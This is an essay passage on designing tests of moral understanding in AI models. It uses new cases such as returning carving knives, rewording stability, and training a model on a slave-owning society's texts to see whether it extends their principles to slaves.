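A model might give a correct answer because the case was in its training data, so researchers need cases that nobody has written about. The best ones would resemble a famous case but call for a different answer. Aquinas held that a keeper should not return property to an owner who means to misuse it, and many writers have discussed an angry man who wants his weapon back. Suppose instead that a caterer asks his neighbour to return a set of carving knives. He is furious because the neighbour promised to bring them back yesterday and a wedding party arrives in an hour. Aquinas's exception does not apply here, so the neighbour should return the knives quickly, but a system that has only learned to associate anger and blades with refusal will advise him to keep them.

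Failure on such cases would be more informative than success, because a successful model may have found a pattern the researchers overlooked. They would therefore have to keep writing new cases, preferably with the important fact in an unexpected place.

Stability under rewording is easier to test. If a nurse's question about her colleague gets opposite advice when she asks it the other way round, the model has no settled judgement for her to rely on. But stability alone proves little, since a program that always recommended reporting the colleague would be stable too. The model's advice should also change when the facts do, for example if the colleague turns out to have a prescription. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure competence by structural conditions rather than by agreement with human answers. People with different moral views could accept the same test,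 but a consistent defender of slavery might do well on it.

Researchers would therefore also need to test whether a model can correct mistakes that are common in its training texts. They could train one only on the writings of a slave-owning society, leaving out anything by abolitionists or slaves. These writings would still contain relevant facts, such as that slaves ran away to find children who had been sold, and principles their authors applied to free people, such as that nobody should part a mother from her baby. The researchers would then ask about the sale of a slave's child, without hinting at the answer. If the model replied that the principle covers slaves too, it would have reached a judgement found in none of its sources.

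Such a model would be doing what some people in slave-owning societies did, and it would be hard to call its judgement borrowed, even though it took its premises from its sources. To rule out the possibility that it was contradicting those sources at random, researchers would have to check that it kept their sound precepts, such as the one about feeding children. They could use only errors that people have already recognized, because otherwise they would not know which answer to count as correct. No choice of training text removes this problem, which McGrath raised about identifying moral experts.

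Grisez or Hills might accept success on all these tests as good evidence of moral understanding, though Grisez would still ask whether the system acted for purposes of its own. But the studies of psychopaths suggest that an intelligent prisoner might judge the cases of the carving knives, the nurse and the slave's child correctly and still commit robbery. To learn whether a system would act on its answers, researchers would have to watch what it did when the right act interfered with its assigned task.
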